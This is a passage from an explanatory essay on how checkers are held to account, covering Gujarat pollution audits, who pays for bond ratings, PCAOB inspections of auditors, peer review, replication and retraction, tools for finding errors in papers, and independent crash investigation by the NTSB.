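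The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the factory was only slightly over the limit, but in over 70 per cent when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The owner of a slightly dirty factory therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Of the three steps of error correction, the experiment greatly improved detection, but factories repaired the problem only where the regulator was likely to act on the auditors' findings.

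The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system received all four and there were too few factories to test each one alone. The researchers also doubt that the changes would work separately. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want to please the factories that might rehire them, and with higher pay alone, they could take the money without reporting more accurately. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, since auditors in the new system reported markedly higher pollution as soon as it began, while reports on the ordinary factories stayed level, but something else might have changed at the same moment. Back-checks may have had one too, since audit firms that had recently undergone one also reported more accurately at ordinary factories, perhaps because they now suspected that a back-check could happen anywhere.

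Auditors in both groups answered to the same regulator, which could end their careers, so the experiment did not compare having an outside authority with having none. Under the old system, however, the regulator had no cheap way to discover that a report was false, and the factory controlled the auditor's income. The results are strong evidence that the power to punish checkers achieves little without independent tests of their work.

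Two years may also be too short to judge such a system, because the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually begin to collude with the auditors. Under either system, roughly three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the most polluted factories have the strongest reason to avoid one. The cost was about 1,300 dollars per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimate the benefits from cleaner air and water at 7,300 dollars.

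### When the people under judgement begin to pay

Payment was only one part of the Gujarat package. In July 1974 Standard & Poor's, an American company that rates bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, switched from charging the investors who used its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so in between the two companies rated the same bonds under different payment arrangements.

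Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improvement in the economy or a change in the quality of bonds should have affected both companies' ratings, so Moody's serves as a control group. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which reduced the interest rate on a typical issue by about 0.1 percentage points, or 51,000 dollars a year in 1974.

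Jiang and colleagues report that Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or that had lower credit quality, which gave the issuer more to gain from a generous rating. This pattern makes it harder to attribute the rise to coincidence, because a general change in the company's methods would probably have affected other bonds as well.

This is good evidence that payment influences a checker, but weaker evidence that it makes a checker wrong. Standard & Poor's ratings moved towards Moody's, but the comparison does not show whose ratings had been more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to follow the bonds for many years and count how many borrowers failed to repay.

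Charging the users of a judgement creates its own conflicts of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants rated companies for paying investors, and their ratings leaned towards whatever suited the client's position. An investor who already owns a bond, for instance, would presumably want it rated highly. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. Replacing one interested payer with another therefore differs from Gujarat's pool, from which auditors received their fees regardless of what they reported. The difference matters for any proposal to change who pays a checker, including in AI evaluation.

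### Inspectors from outside the profession

Since 2003, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the firms that audit American listed companies, though the companies still hire and pay those firms. Previously, audit firms inspected one another about every three years under peer review, which the profession funded. Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can demand explanations, require improvements and impose fines. It meets the definition of an outside authority over audit firms because its money comes largely from fees on listed companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members.

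This change comes closer to testing the outside-authority claim than the Gujarat experiment does, because the auditors had inspectors both before and after it. But inspections also became more frequent for the largest firms, and the penalties became heavier, so the comparison still does not isolate the effect of outside authority.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether investors trusted company accounts more once the PCAOB had inspected the auditors. They measured trust by how strongly share prices reacted to surprising profits. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 2.00 dollars a share and it reports 2.20. The share price may rise by only 1 per cent if investors doubt the figure, but it will rise further if they trust it more.

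To separate the effect of the inspections from other changes around 2003, Gipper and colleagues compared American companies with foreign ones that were also listed in the United States but had foreign auditors whom the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Before the inspections began, price reactions in the two groups had followed similar trends. After the first full inspections, reactions to the American companies' profits became almost 20 per cent stronger relative to those for the foreign companies, so a rise of 1 per cent in the example would become nearly 1.2 per cent. The first, limited inspections in 2003 had a much weaker effect.

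The researchers could make a cleaner comparison among small audit firms, because the PCAOB took three years to inspect them all. Companies whose auditors had not yet been inspected could serve as the control group for companies whose auditors had. Reactions grew stronger in this comparison too.

Other explanations fit the details less well. If investors had been recovering from the Enron scandal, the effect should have been greatest among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, but it was not. If new rules on companies' internal controls had been the cause, exempt companies should have shown a weaker effect, but theirs was stronger. Two of the three researchers had held advisory or research positions at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study.

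The main limitation is that Gipper and colleagues measured trust, which can rise without any improvement in the accounts. Investors might be as impressed by a strict-looking inspector who finds nothing as by one who finds real faults. Research on foreign auditors helps because it covers the audits themselves. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including those abroad, but some foreign governments have refused to let its inspectors in.

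Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals as a natural experiment. Auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator, as well as in those that did not, so the quality or independence of an outside authority probably matters in addition to its existence.

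However, governments did not decide at random whether to admit the inspectors, and Lamoreaux describes the result as an association. More warnings also do not necessarily mean more accurate warnings, because an auditor who fears an inspection might warn about healthy companies as well as failing ones. Measuring accuracy would require counting how many of the companies that received a warning later failed, and how many companies failed without one.

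A company with no American listing is outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction, but it may use the same auditor as a company that has one. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied such companies in 55 countries and found that their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection. Auditors who were only tidying the files that inspectors might open would have had no reason to change these audits. The finding suggests that inspection can lead an audit firm to repair its general methods.

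DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that inspections improved audits of companies' internal controls. They point out that the benefits might not have spread to a firm's other clients, because inspectors do not choose audits at random and the faults they find may be unusual. Audit firms also have a reason to resist costly improvements, since a stricter auditor may lose clients.

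How often inspectors come may matter too. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection (2016)* compares small and medium-sized audit firms on either side of the 100-client threshold, which separates yearly inspection from inspection every three years, and associates yearly inspection with more rigorous audits. Firms above the threshold differ from those below it in other ways, but the researchers also examined firms that had switched schedules, which makes those differences a less likely explanation.

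### Why a falling deficiency rate is hard to interpret

As its own measure of audit quality, the PCAOB publishes the share of each large audit firm's inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), this deficiency rate was 26 per cent in the 2023 inspections, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025.

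The latest rates differ greatly between firms. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports 5 per cent at Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9 per cent at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13 per cent at KPMG, but 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, the two next-largest firms. The PCAOB also inspects the auditors of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of these audits in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before.

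An auditor who collects too little evidence may still approve accurate accounts, so these figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, counted only one company that had to correct its accounts among the 312 audits inspected at the six firms. The rates also don't represent all audits, because inspectors choose most of their cases for being risky.

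A published deficiency rate also depends on the inspectors. Suppose 25 of every 100 inspected audits are deficient, and inspectors find and publish 80 per cent of these faults. The published rate is then 20 per cent. It would fall to 8 per cent if auditors improved so much that only 10 in 100 audits were deficient, but also if the audits stayed the same and inspectors found and published only 32 per cent of the faults. Similarly, a rising rate may reflect better inspection rather than worse audits.

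George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains all of the latest fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the probability that chance alone produced the fall from 20 to 8 per cent at 1 in 14,000. This makes luck an unlikely explanation but does not show whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient.

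Kramer bases this suspicion mainly on what happens between an inspection and the publication of its report. An audit firm sees a draft, can ask the PCAOB's board to remove findings, and can then appeal to the SEC. In 2025 the four big firms' reports all carried the same date, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. This might mean that some firms had successfully contested their results, though Kramer admits that this is speculation. The SEC does sometimes intervene. The PCAOB changed one earlier report because of an SEC decision, according to *PCAOB Posts Eight New Inspection Reports, One Expanded Report, and One Updated Report* (PCAOB, 2026).

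However, the PCAOB's acting chair said in September 2025 that preliminary results already showed fewer faults, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). The present chair and most of the present board took office months later, so they cannot have caused the whole decline. The high fault rates at BDO, at Grant Thornton and among brokerage auditors also count against a general loss of rigour, although they do not rule out leniency towards the four most influential firms.

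The suspicion arises partly because the PCAOB has come under pressure from the SEC, which oversees it. The PCAOB describes itself as a nonprofit corporation (PCAOB, 2026), but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 the SEC can dismiss board members without giving a reason. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the SEC's request, and the SEC later replaced most of the board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a former Ernst & Young partner, as is the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on audit firms' appeals. Kramer asks whether they stood aside from decisions about Ernst & Young, whose deficiency rate fell the most, from 28 per cent to 5 per cent.

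The board's budget and enforcement have declined too. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board cut its 2026 budget by 9 per cent, to 362 million dollars, and its members' pay by about half. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and fines fell by half to about 17.6 million dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Fewer cases might reflect better conduct by auditors or less effort by the PCAOB, so these figures are ambiguous in the same way as the deficiency rate.

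The PCAOB nevertheless keeps its legal powers, and it was still reorganising itself in November 2026, when it created five enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It also plans to overhaul its inspections. An advisory council it set up in May 2026 has discussed paying more attention to audit firms' quality-control systems and changing the contents of inspection reports (PCAOB, 2026, *PCAOB Posts Discussion Materials From Summer 2026 Meetings of the Inspections Modernization Council*). Such changes might improve the inspections, but they would also make it hard to compare the rates before and after them.

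A back-check could settle much of the argument. A second team of inspectors could re-examine a random sample of audits from 2024 and 2025, mixed together, without knowing the first team's conclusions. If the second team found far fewer faults in the 2025 audits, the auditors had improved. If it found about as many in both years, the first team had become more lenient or somebody had removed its findings. Outsiders cannot run this test because the law keeps inspection files and draft reports confidential.

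Even the second team would have to judge how much evidence is enough, and two careful inspectors may disagree about that. Gujarat's back-checkers had an easier task because each pollutant had a unit, a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, and the factory was usually still emitting it when they arrived some days later. The researchers could therefore quantify an auditor's error and base a bonus on it.

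Many people who check knowledge have nothing comparable to measure. A referee judges whether an argument is sound, a historian whether a document is authentic, and an engineer whether a list of hazards is complete. An authority could pay them for agreeing with a second expert, but if they could guess that expert's opinion, they would have the same reason to conform as Tetlock's students had when they knew their questioner's politics.

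## How well science corrects its own errors

Science is the usual example of a system that corrects itself with little outside control. Its best-known check is peer review, in which a journal asks a few specialists, called referees, to read a paper before publication. Since the 1990s, medical editors have tested how much referees notice by deliberately putting mistakes into a manuscript and counting how many each referee finds.

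### What reviewers and replicators find

At the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that was about to appear and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Some reviewers had to sign their reports and some did not know who had written the paper, but neither condition changed the number of weaknesses they found. Signing makes a reviewer slightly more answerable, but only to the authors, who would be happy with a lenient report. That is far from the well-informed audience, interested in accuracy, that Lerner and Tetlock thought necessary.

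In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Most received training between papers, but it had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, also concluded from ten studies that training may improve error detection slightly.

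These counts are a little unfair to reviewers, who may stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper. Over 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection had noticed that patients were assigned to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the other reviewers. Editors usually consult more than one reviewer, but even three who each had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing an error would all miss it about a third of the time.

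Many reviewers could not check a paper's accuracy even if they had the time. According to *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place*, journals rarely make such checks a priority and typically do not require authors to report their research openly enough to allow them. Simple arithmetic can reveal some mistakes. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a published average of 3.47 is impossible. *Statistical heartburn*, an analysis of four flawed papers from one laboratory, mentions a study that found at least one apparently incorrect average in about half of the articles it examined.

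Repeating a study can reveal errors that reviewers missed. The largest recent attempt to do this is SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. As part of it, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). They counted a replication as successful if it produced a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 49 per cent of the papers replicated, while other standards gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

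The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. Researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got precisely the published result for 54 per cent of them. The figure was 77 per cent where the authors had shared both data and code, and 11 per cent where the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Part of that gap may arise because careful authors are more willing to share.

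SCORE's teams could complete replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers and tended to choose feasible ones, so the replicated papers were not a random sample of social science. Many important results have had no comparable replication attempt. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for only 24 of the 89 highly cited medical studies that met its criteria.

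Researchers often have a good idea which findings are weak. In the SCORE programme, two groups predicted replication outcomes correctly 76 and 78 per cent of the time. If specialists can do this, it is odd that journals accept so many weak papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards to more interesting results, but acknowledge that their data cannot test this.

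### Why a failed replication does not identify the mistake

A replication rate of 49 per cent does not mean that half of the findings are false, because when two studies disagree, either may be wrong, or both may be right about different circumstances. In 2016 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues criticised an earlier project that had repeated 100 psychology studies. They pointed out that one original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The Scientist's *Reproducibility Crisis Not So Bad?* reports that they also objected that a single attempt at each study was not enough.

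Researchers can settle such a dispute by running the study again and changing the feature that the critics blame. In 2020 a large group of psychologists did this for ten of the disputed studies, using bigger samples and methods that experts had reviewed beforehand. The effects were about as small as in the first replications. Poor copying of the original methods therefore did not explain these failures, although Gilbert's complaint was reasonable.

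Failed replications may also be due to chance. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6 per cent probability of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but if the true effect were half as large, the same replication would fail to detect it more than a third of the time. Published effects are often exaggerated, as in Romero's simulations, so a failed replication may mean that an effect is small rather than absent.

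Replicators also make mistakes, which can be as hard to correct as anyone else's. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several replications from the 2015 project whose data turned out to be invalid. The original authors found the faults and wrote responses, most of which are now posted online with the replication reports, but the official verdict of "failed" did not change. A successful replication can also mislead. If a questionnaire measures politeness when its designers think it measures honesty, everyone who uses it may get the same result and draw the same wrong conclusion.

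All this allows both sides of a dispute to continue. *Psychology, replication & beyond* compares psychology to trench warfare, with researchers abandoning ideas largely because they lose interest in them. A false theory may disappear this way, but if no one works out what went wrong, the theories that replace it can rely on the same faulty questionnaire.

### Getting a known error fixed

In 2014 the biostatistician David Allison noticed that a paper on children's fast-food consumption had overestimated its effect on their weight by more than tenfold. He and others wrote to the journal, and a few months later the authors retracted the paper. This encouraged Allison and his colleagues to pursue more than 25 other serious errors over about 18 months, as they reported in *A tragedy of errors* (2016). They identified at least a dozen more but had to stop because the work took too much time.

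The researchers detected most of the errors just by reading, but getting them corrected was harder. In one case, a journal took 11 months to accept their letter and decide to retract the article. In another, an outside statistical review confirmed the error, but the authors refused to retract the paper, and the journal left it in place and published the criticism alongside it. Journals asked for fees of $1,716 and $2,100 to publish corrections of other people's mistakes. One publisher said it would charge authors $10,000 to withdraw their own paper, which gives them a strong reason not to look for errors in it.

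The experience of Allison's group shows how correction can fail even when everybody agrees that there is a mistake. It does not give an error rate for nutrition research, because the group chose papers that happened to catch their attention. Critics of published work may also find it hard to get journals to consider their criticisms. *Science may be self-correcting, but what about the scientific journals?* describes a journal that rejected a failed replication without sending it to reviewers and suggested a less visible journal.

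The time it takes to retract a paper varies widely. A 2013 study of about 2,000 retracted biomedical papers found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. This average excludes flawed papers not yet retracted, so the true delay is longer. In 2020 *The Lancet* withdrew a study of hydroxychloroquine as a Covid-19 treatment 13 days after publishing it, because the company that supplied the data would not let independent reviewers see all of it. The same journal took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, including six years after a journalist exposed serious problems with the research.

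Retraction reduces a paper's influence, and one study put the fall in yearly citations at about 65 per cent. But two information scientists examined some 13,000 citations made to biomedical papers after they were retracted, and found that only about 5 per cent mentioned the retraction.

A failed replication has a much weaker effect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined 80 papers from three replication projects and found that papers that failed to replicate had about 150 more citations on average than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result*, followed four psychology findings and found that most articles citing the original study did not cite the replication. About half of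 the articles that cited both and still favoured the original gave a reason.

A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), is more encouraging. It compared the citations of 228 papers before and after a failed replication. Afterwards, citations were about 14 per cent lower than expected, and the gap widened with time. Comparing papers with their own past avoids some of the problems of comparing popular papers with obscure ones, but other things might also have changed, such as growing doubts about a whole line of research. Even if the failed replications caused the entire fall, the papers still received most of the citations expected without them.

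A finding's original authors can do more than anyone else to speed up its correction, but they also have the most to lose from it. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports experiments in which people's belief in a finding dropped sharply when its authors conceded that new data had invalidated it.

### Who can compel a correction

A journal controls what it publishes, so it can add a warning to a paper or retract it without the authors' consent. It cannot search a laboratory or seize a computer, but it can treat a refusal to explain as a reason for retraction, and one of the journals that Allison's group wrote to did so. Journals can also hire investigators. *Recent economics fraud scandal raises the general question* describes a case in which the American Economic Association paid an independent font specialist to assess whether ten images an author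 had supplied were authentic. Few journals investigate this thoroughly, and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises them, cannot make them do so.

Universities, unlike journals, can take possession of notebooks and data files, question staff and dismiss people. But a university that finds misconduct may lose grants and reputation, so it has an interest in not finding any. Funders can stop paying and can sometimes recover their money. In 2019 Duke University paid the US government $112.5 million to settle a former employee's lawsuit claiming that it had used falsified data to obtain grants.

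National offices that handle research misconduct have limited powers. The US Office of Research Integrity oversees how universities investigate suspected misconduct in federally funded health research. Researchers found guilty can lose access to federal funding for years, but the office cannot order journals to retract papers. In Sweden, an independent national board has decided since 2020 whether researchers committed misconduct, but their employers still choose the punishment. British universities investigate their own staff.

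Outside powers mattered in the Wakefield case. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, could require evidence and hear witnesses, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper within days of the council's 2010 ruling. But the council was judging the doctors' conduct, not the truth of a finding. Research-integrity offices similarly handle only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so they can't act on honest mistakes, which cause the vast majority of inaccurate publications, according to *The Scientist*. A critic who reports an honest miscalculation usually has nowhere to appeal if the journal ignores the complaint.

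### Paying people and programming machines to find errors

Critics rarely get paid for this work either. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bern started ERROR, a programme modelled on the rewards software companies offer for finding security flaws. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 depending on how serious the errors are. The authors also receive a small payment, and more if the reviewer finds nothing serious. The programme set aside 250,000 francs for about 100 papers.

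ERROR pays reviewers for their effort as well as for the errors they find, so they have less reason to exaggerate trivial mistakes. But authors must agree to take part, and careful authors are probably more willing, so even a reliable count of the errors found would understate how common errors are elsewhere. The programme published only a few reviews in its first year, too few to establish how often they find errors.

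Software can search far more papers, and without anyone's consent. An early program called statcheck recalculated the statistical significance of published results from the other numbers in the same sentence. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it could read, and in about one in eight the inconsistency might have changed a conclusion. In 2016 a Dutch researcher used it to post automatic reports on some 50,000 papers. Some authors were annoyed, particularly when the report concerned a harmless rounding error.

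Language models can also look for mistakes in reasoning. Interest in this grew after researchers warned in a widely reported 2024 study of a toxic flame retardant in black plastic kitchen utensils. They had miscalculated 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, so exposure that seemed close to the safe limit was less than a tenth of it. Several projects then used language models to check published papers. One of them, YesNoError, had scanned about 37,000 by early 2025. Nick Brown, a specialist in finding such errors, examined 40 papers it had flagged and judged 14 to be false alarms.

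AI models' success at finding errors in papers has varied widely with the model and the task. In an early test described in *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, GPT-4 found 7 of 13 planted errors, about as many as human reviewers. A 2025 benchmark used 83 papers with known errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 per cent of the errors, and only 6 per cent of its reports matched a known one, though some of the others may have been real errors nobody had noticed. Later that year, researchers used a newer model to check papers from AI conferences, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes they reviewed, or 83 per cent, most of them minor. The models available at the end of 2026 are much stronger than any of these.

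If serious errors are rare, even a very good program for detecting them will raise mostly false alarms. If 20 papers in 1,000 contain a serious error, a program that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will produce 49 false alarms. Someone has to separate these from the real errors before a journal acts.

Making errors easier to detect also creates more work for the people responsible for repairing them. In the invented field described earlier, perfect detection cut the stock of errors to 25, but if the extra reports also halved the chance that editors repaired a diagnosed error, the stock would be 50. Allison's group struggled to get answers to 25 complaints, and a program can generate thousands in a week.

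### Whether the long run is good enough

The psychologists Vazire and Holcombe (2021) argue that nobody should call a field self-correcting without evidence. They consider peer review and institutional committees inadequate and propose looking for "observable self-correction indicators". These cover transparency, such as whether outsiders can inspect the data, and critical appraisal, meaning whether people do inspect the data and publish what they find. Vazire and Holcombe expect fields to differ and think psychology and biomedicine fall far short.

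Data sharing and published criticism are easier to observe than truth, but they measure a field's efforts to correct errors, not its accuracy. A field could publish every dataset and criticise every paper and still be wrong because all its members used the same misleading questionnaire. Data-sharing rules are still informative, because outsiders cannot find many errors without the data.

Defenders of science reply that it shouldn't be judged by individual papers. Tyner and colleagues write that whether one study replicated matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates and explanations improve until they account for the differences between studies. Some evidence supports this. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* mentions signs that research on social priming, the idea that subtle cues strongly influence behaviour, declined rapidly after many of its findings failed to replicate.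 The widening fall in citations found by Clark and colleagues also fits this account.

Much of the disagreement is about which results count as accepted. The social sciences look unreliable if every published paper counts, but they would probably look better if only conclusions that have survived decades of testing did, and physics and chemistry would look better still. But doctors, officials and journalists do not wait decades before using results. For much of the twentieth century, parents were advised to put babies to sleep on their fronts. By 1970 the available studies, taken together, already showed that this raised the risk of sudden death, yet the advice did not change widely until about 1990. British researchers later estimated that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 50,000 deaths in Western countries.

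This evidence is therefore consistent with the correction claim but doesn't prove it. In the fields SCORE examined, correction is slow and many papers do not replicate. But small samples and a preference for positive results would put false findings into journals even if correction were fast, so preventing errors might improve these fields as much as correcting them would. The sleeping advice is better evidence for the claim, because the information needed to correct the advice existed but nobody had the job of assembling it.

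The claim about institutions has more support. SCORE involved 865 researchers and public money, whereas Allison's group had to give up. An institution needs the means to find errors as well as the task, since reviewers have the task but often lack the time and data. Rules that require authors to share data and code are one of the cheapest ways to supply those means, and journals have strengthened these rules since the papers in SCORE appeared.

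It is much harder to tell whether answering to an outside authority improves error correction, because almost every journal, reviewer and replicator answers mainly to other scientists. No comparable group of journals has to explain to an outside body how it handles reported errors. Polanyi, who defended scientists' right to govern themselves, could point out that scientists organised the replication projects and journals adopted the data-sharing rules without any authority ordering them to. His critics could reply that after decades of complaints an editor can still ignore a proven mistake. Sweden's national board does not settle the question, because it deals only with misconduct, which is too rare to have much effect on the share of published findings that are true. A useful test would have an independent body audit how randomly chosen journals handle complaints, then compare how many confirmed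 errors the audited and unaudited journals had corrected a year later.

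## Outside investigators and outside interference: aviation, climate assessment and political control

American aviation has the outside scrutiny that scientific journals lack. When an airliner crashes, a separate government agency investigates, publishes the cause and can require the transport department to say in writing what it will change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, called in outsiders after an embarrassing error but kept control of its findings. Soviet political leaders themselves decided the findings of genetics.

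Individual cases like these can prove that an arrangement is possible and show how it works or fails, but they can't show how often each happens. Historians and journalists write about famous disasters and scandals, and nobody keeps a list of similar bodies with unremarkable records.

### Moving the crash investigator out of the transport department

For decades, the American bodies that regulated flying also investigated crashes. From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board both examined accidents and wrote safety rules, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. In 1967 Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) but placed it in the new Department of Transportation. The same department contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose decisions in certifying aircraft and running air traffic control could contribute to a crash.

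In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew off over Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed the plane, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a safer lock and vents in the cabin floor. The head of the FAA instead accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to improve the doors. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost the same door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Later that year Congress voted to take the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" of every other federal agency.

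Independence alone would not have saved the passengers near Paris, because the NTSB had already made the right recommendation but had no power to enforce it, and it still has none. Independence matters more for finding problems. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, NTSB investigators searched the FAA's own data. They found 15,214 times in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner came within 400 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally near the airport. An FAA employee could have found the same figure, but would then have had to report their own employer's neglect.

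### From wreckage to recommendation

The NTSB relies on the organisations it investigates for technical knowledge. The airline, the manufacturer and the FAA can supply experts, who report to the NTSB during the investigation. The NTSB's *The Party System* describes how these "parties" check the factual reports but take no part in the analysis. They can submit their own proposed findings, which go into a public file with the factual reports. Lawyers may not take part. The NTSB can compel witnesses to testify under oath.

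Staff then write a draft that sets out the evidence and proposes a probable cause. An office director can approve some reports, while others go to a public meeting where the five Board members vote on the cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft (NTSB (2024)). The arrangement is a compromise between informed judgement and independent judgement, in O'Neill's terms. A manufacturer's engineers are still close to the evidence from the first day, and a RAND study warned in 2000 about the conflicts of interest this creates.

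The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the secretary of transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for any part it adopts and reasons for any part it refuses. The NTSB publishes these answers, and Congress receives a yearly report on refused and unfinished recommendations about airlines. The department's own rules shorten the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations (DOT (2026)). The NTSB can therefore demand reasons but cannot overrule the regulator, and its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states that it can only recommend and advocate.

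Investigations of this kind usually begin after people have died, so aviation also needs a way to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing 92 people, after its pilots misunderstood how low they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

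The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it did not involve an accident or a crime. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They are useful for discovering hazards but not for estimating how common those hazards are, since people choose what to report and nobody verifies most of it.

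### What the safety figures leave open

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over the same period, aircraft gained more reliable engines, better weather radar and automatic warnings when they flew too close to the ground, and pilots trained in better simulators. Some of these improvements followed accident investigations, but others would have come anyway. A fairer test of whether independent investigation makes flying safer would compare countries that made their investigators independent in different years.

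The record of recommendations is just as hard to interpret. By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them. Recipients had carried out 82 per cent of the closed ones, or about two-thirds of all those issued. But the NTSB judges the responses to its own recommendations, and it may avoid recommending what it expects recipients to refuse. Some recipients were probably planning the change already. A new warning sign also counts the same as a redesigned door, although refusing to redesign the door can lead to hundreds of deaths.

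### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

American law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who act for the FAA but are paid by the company. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

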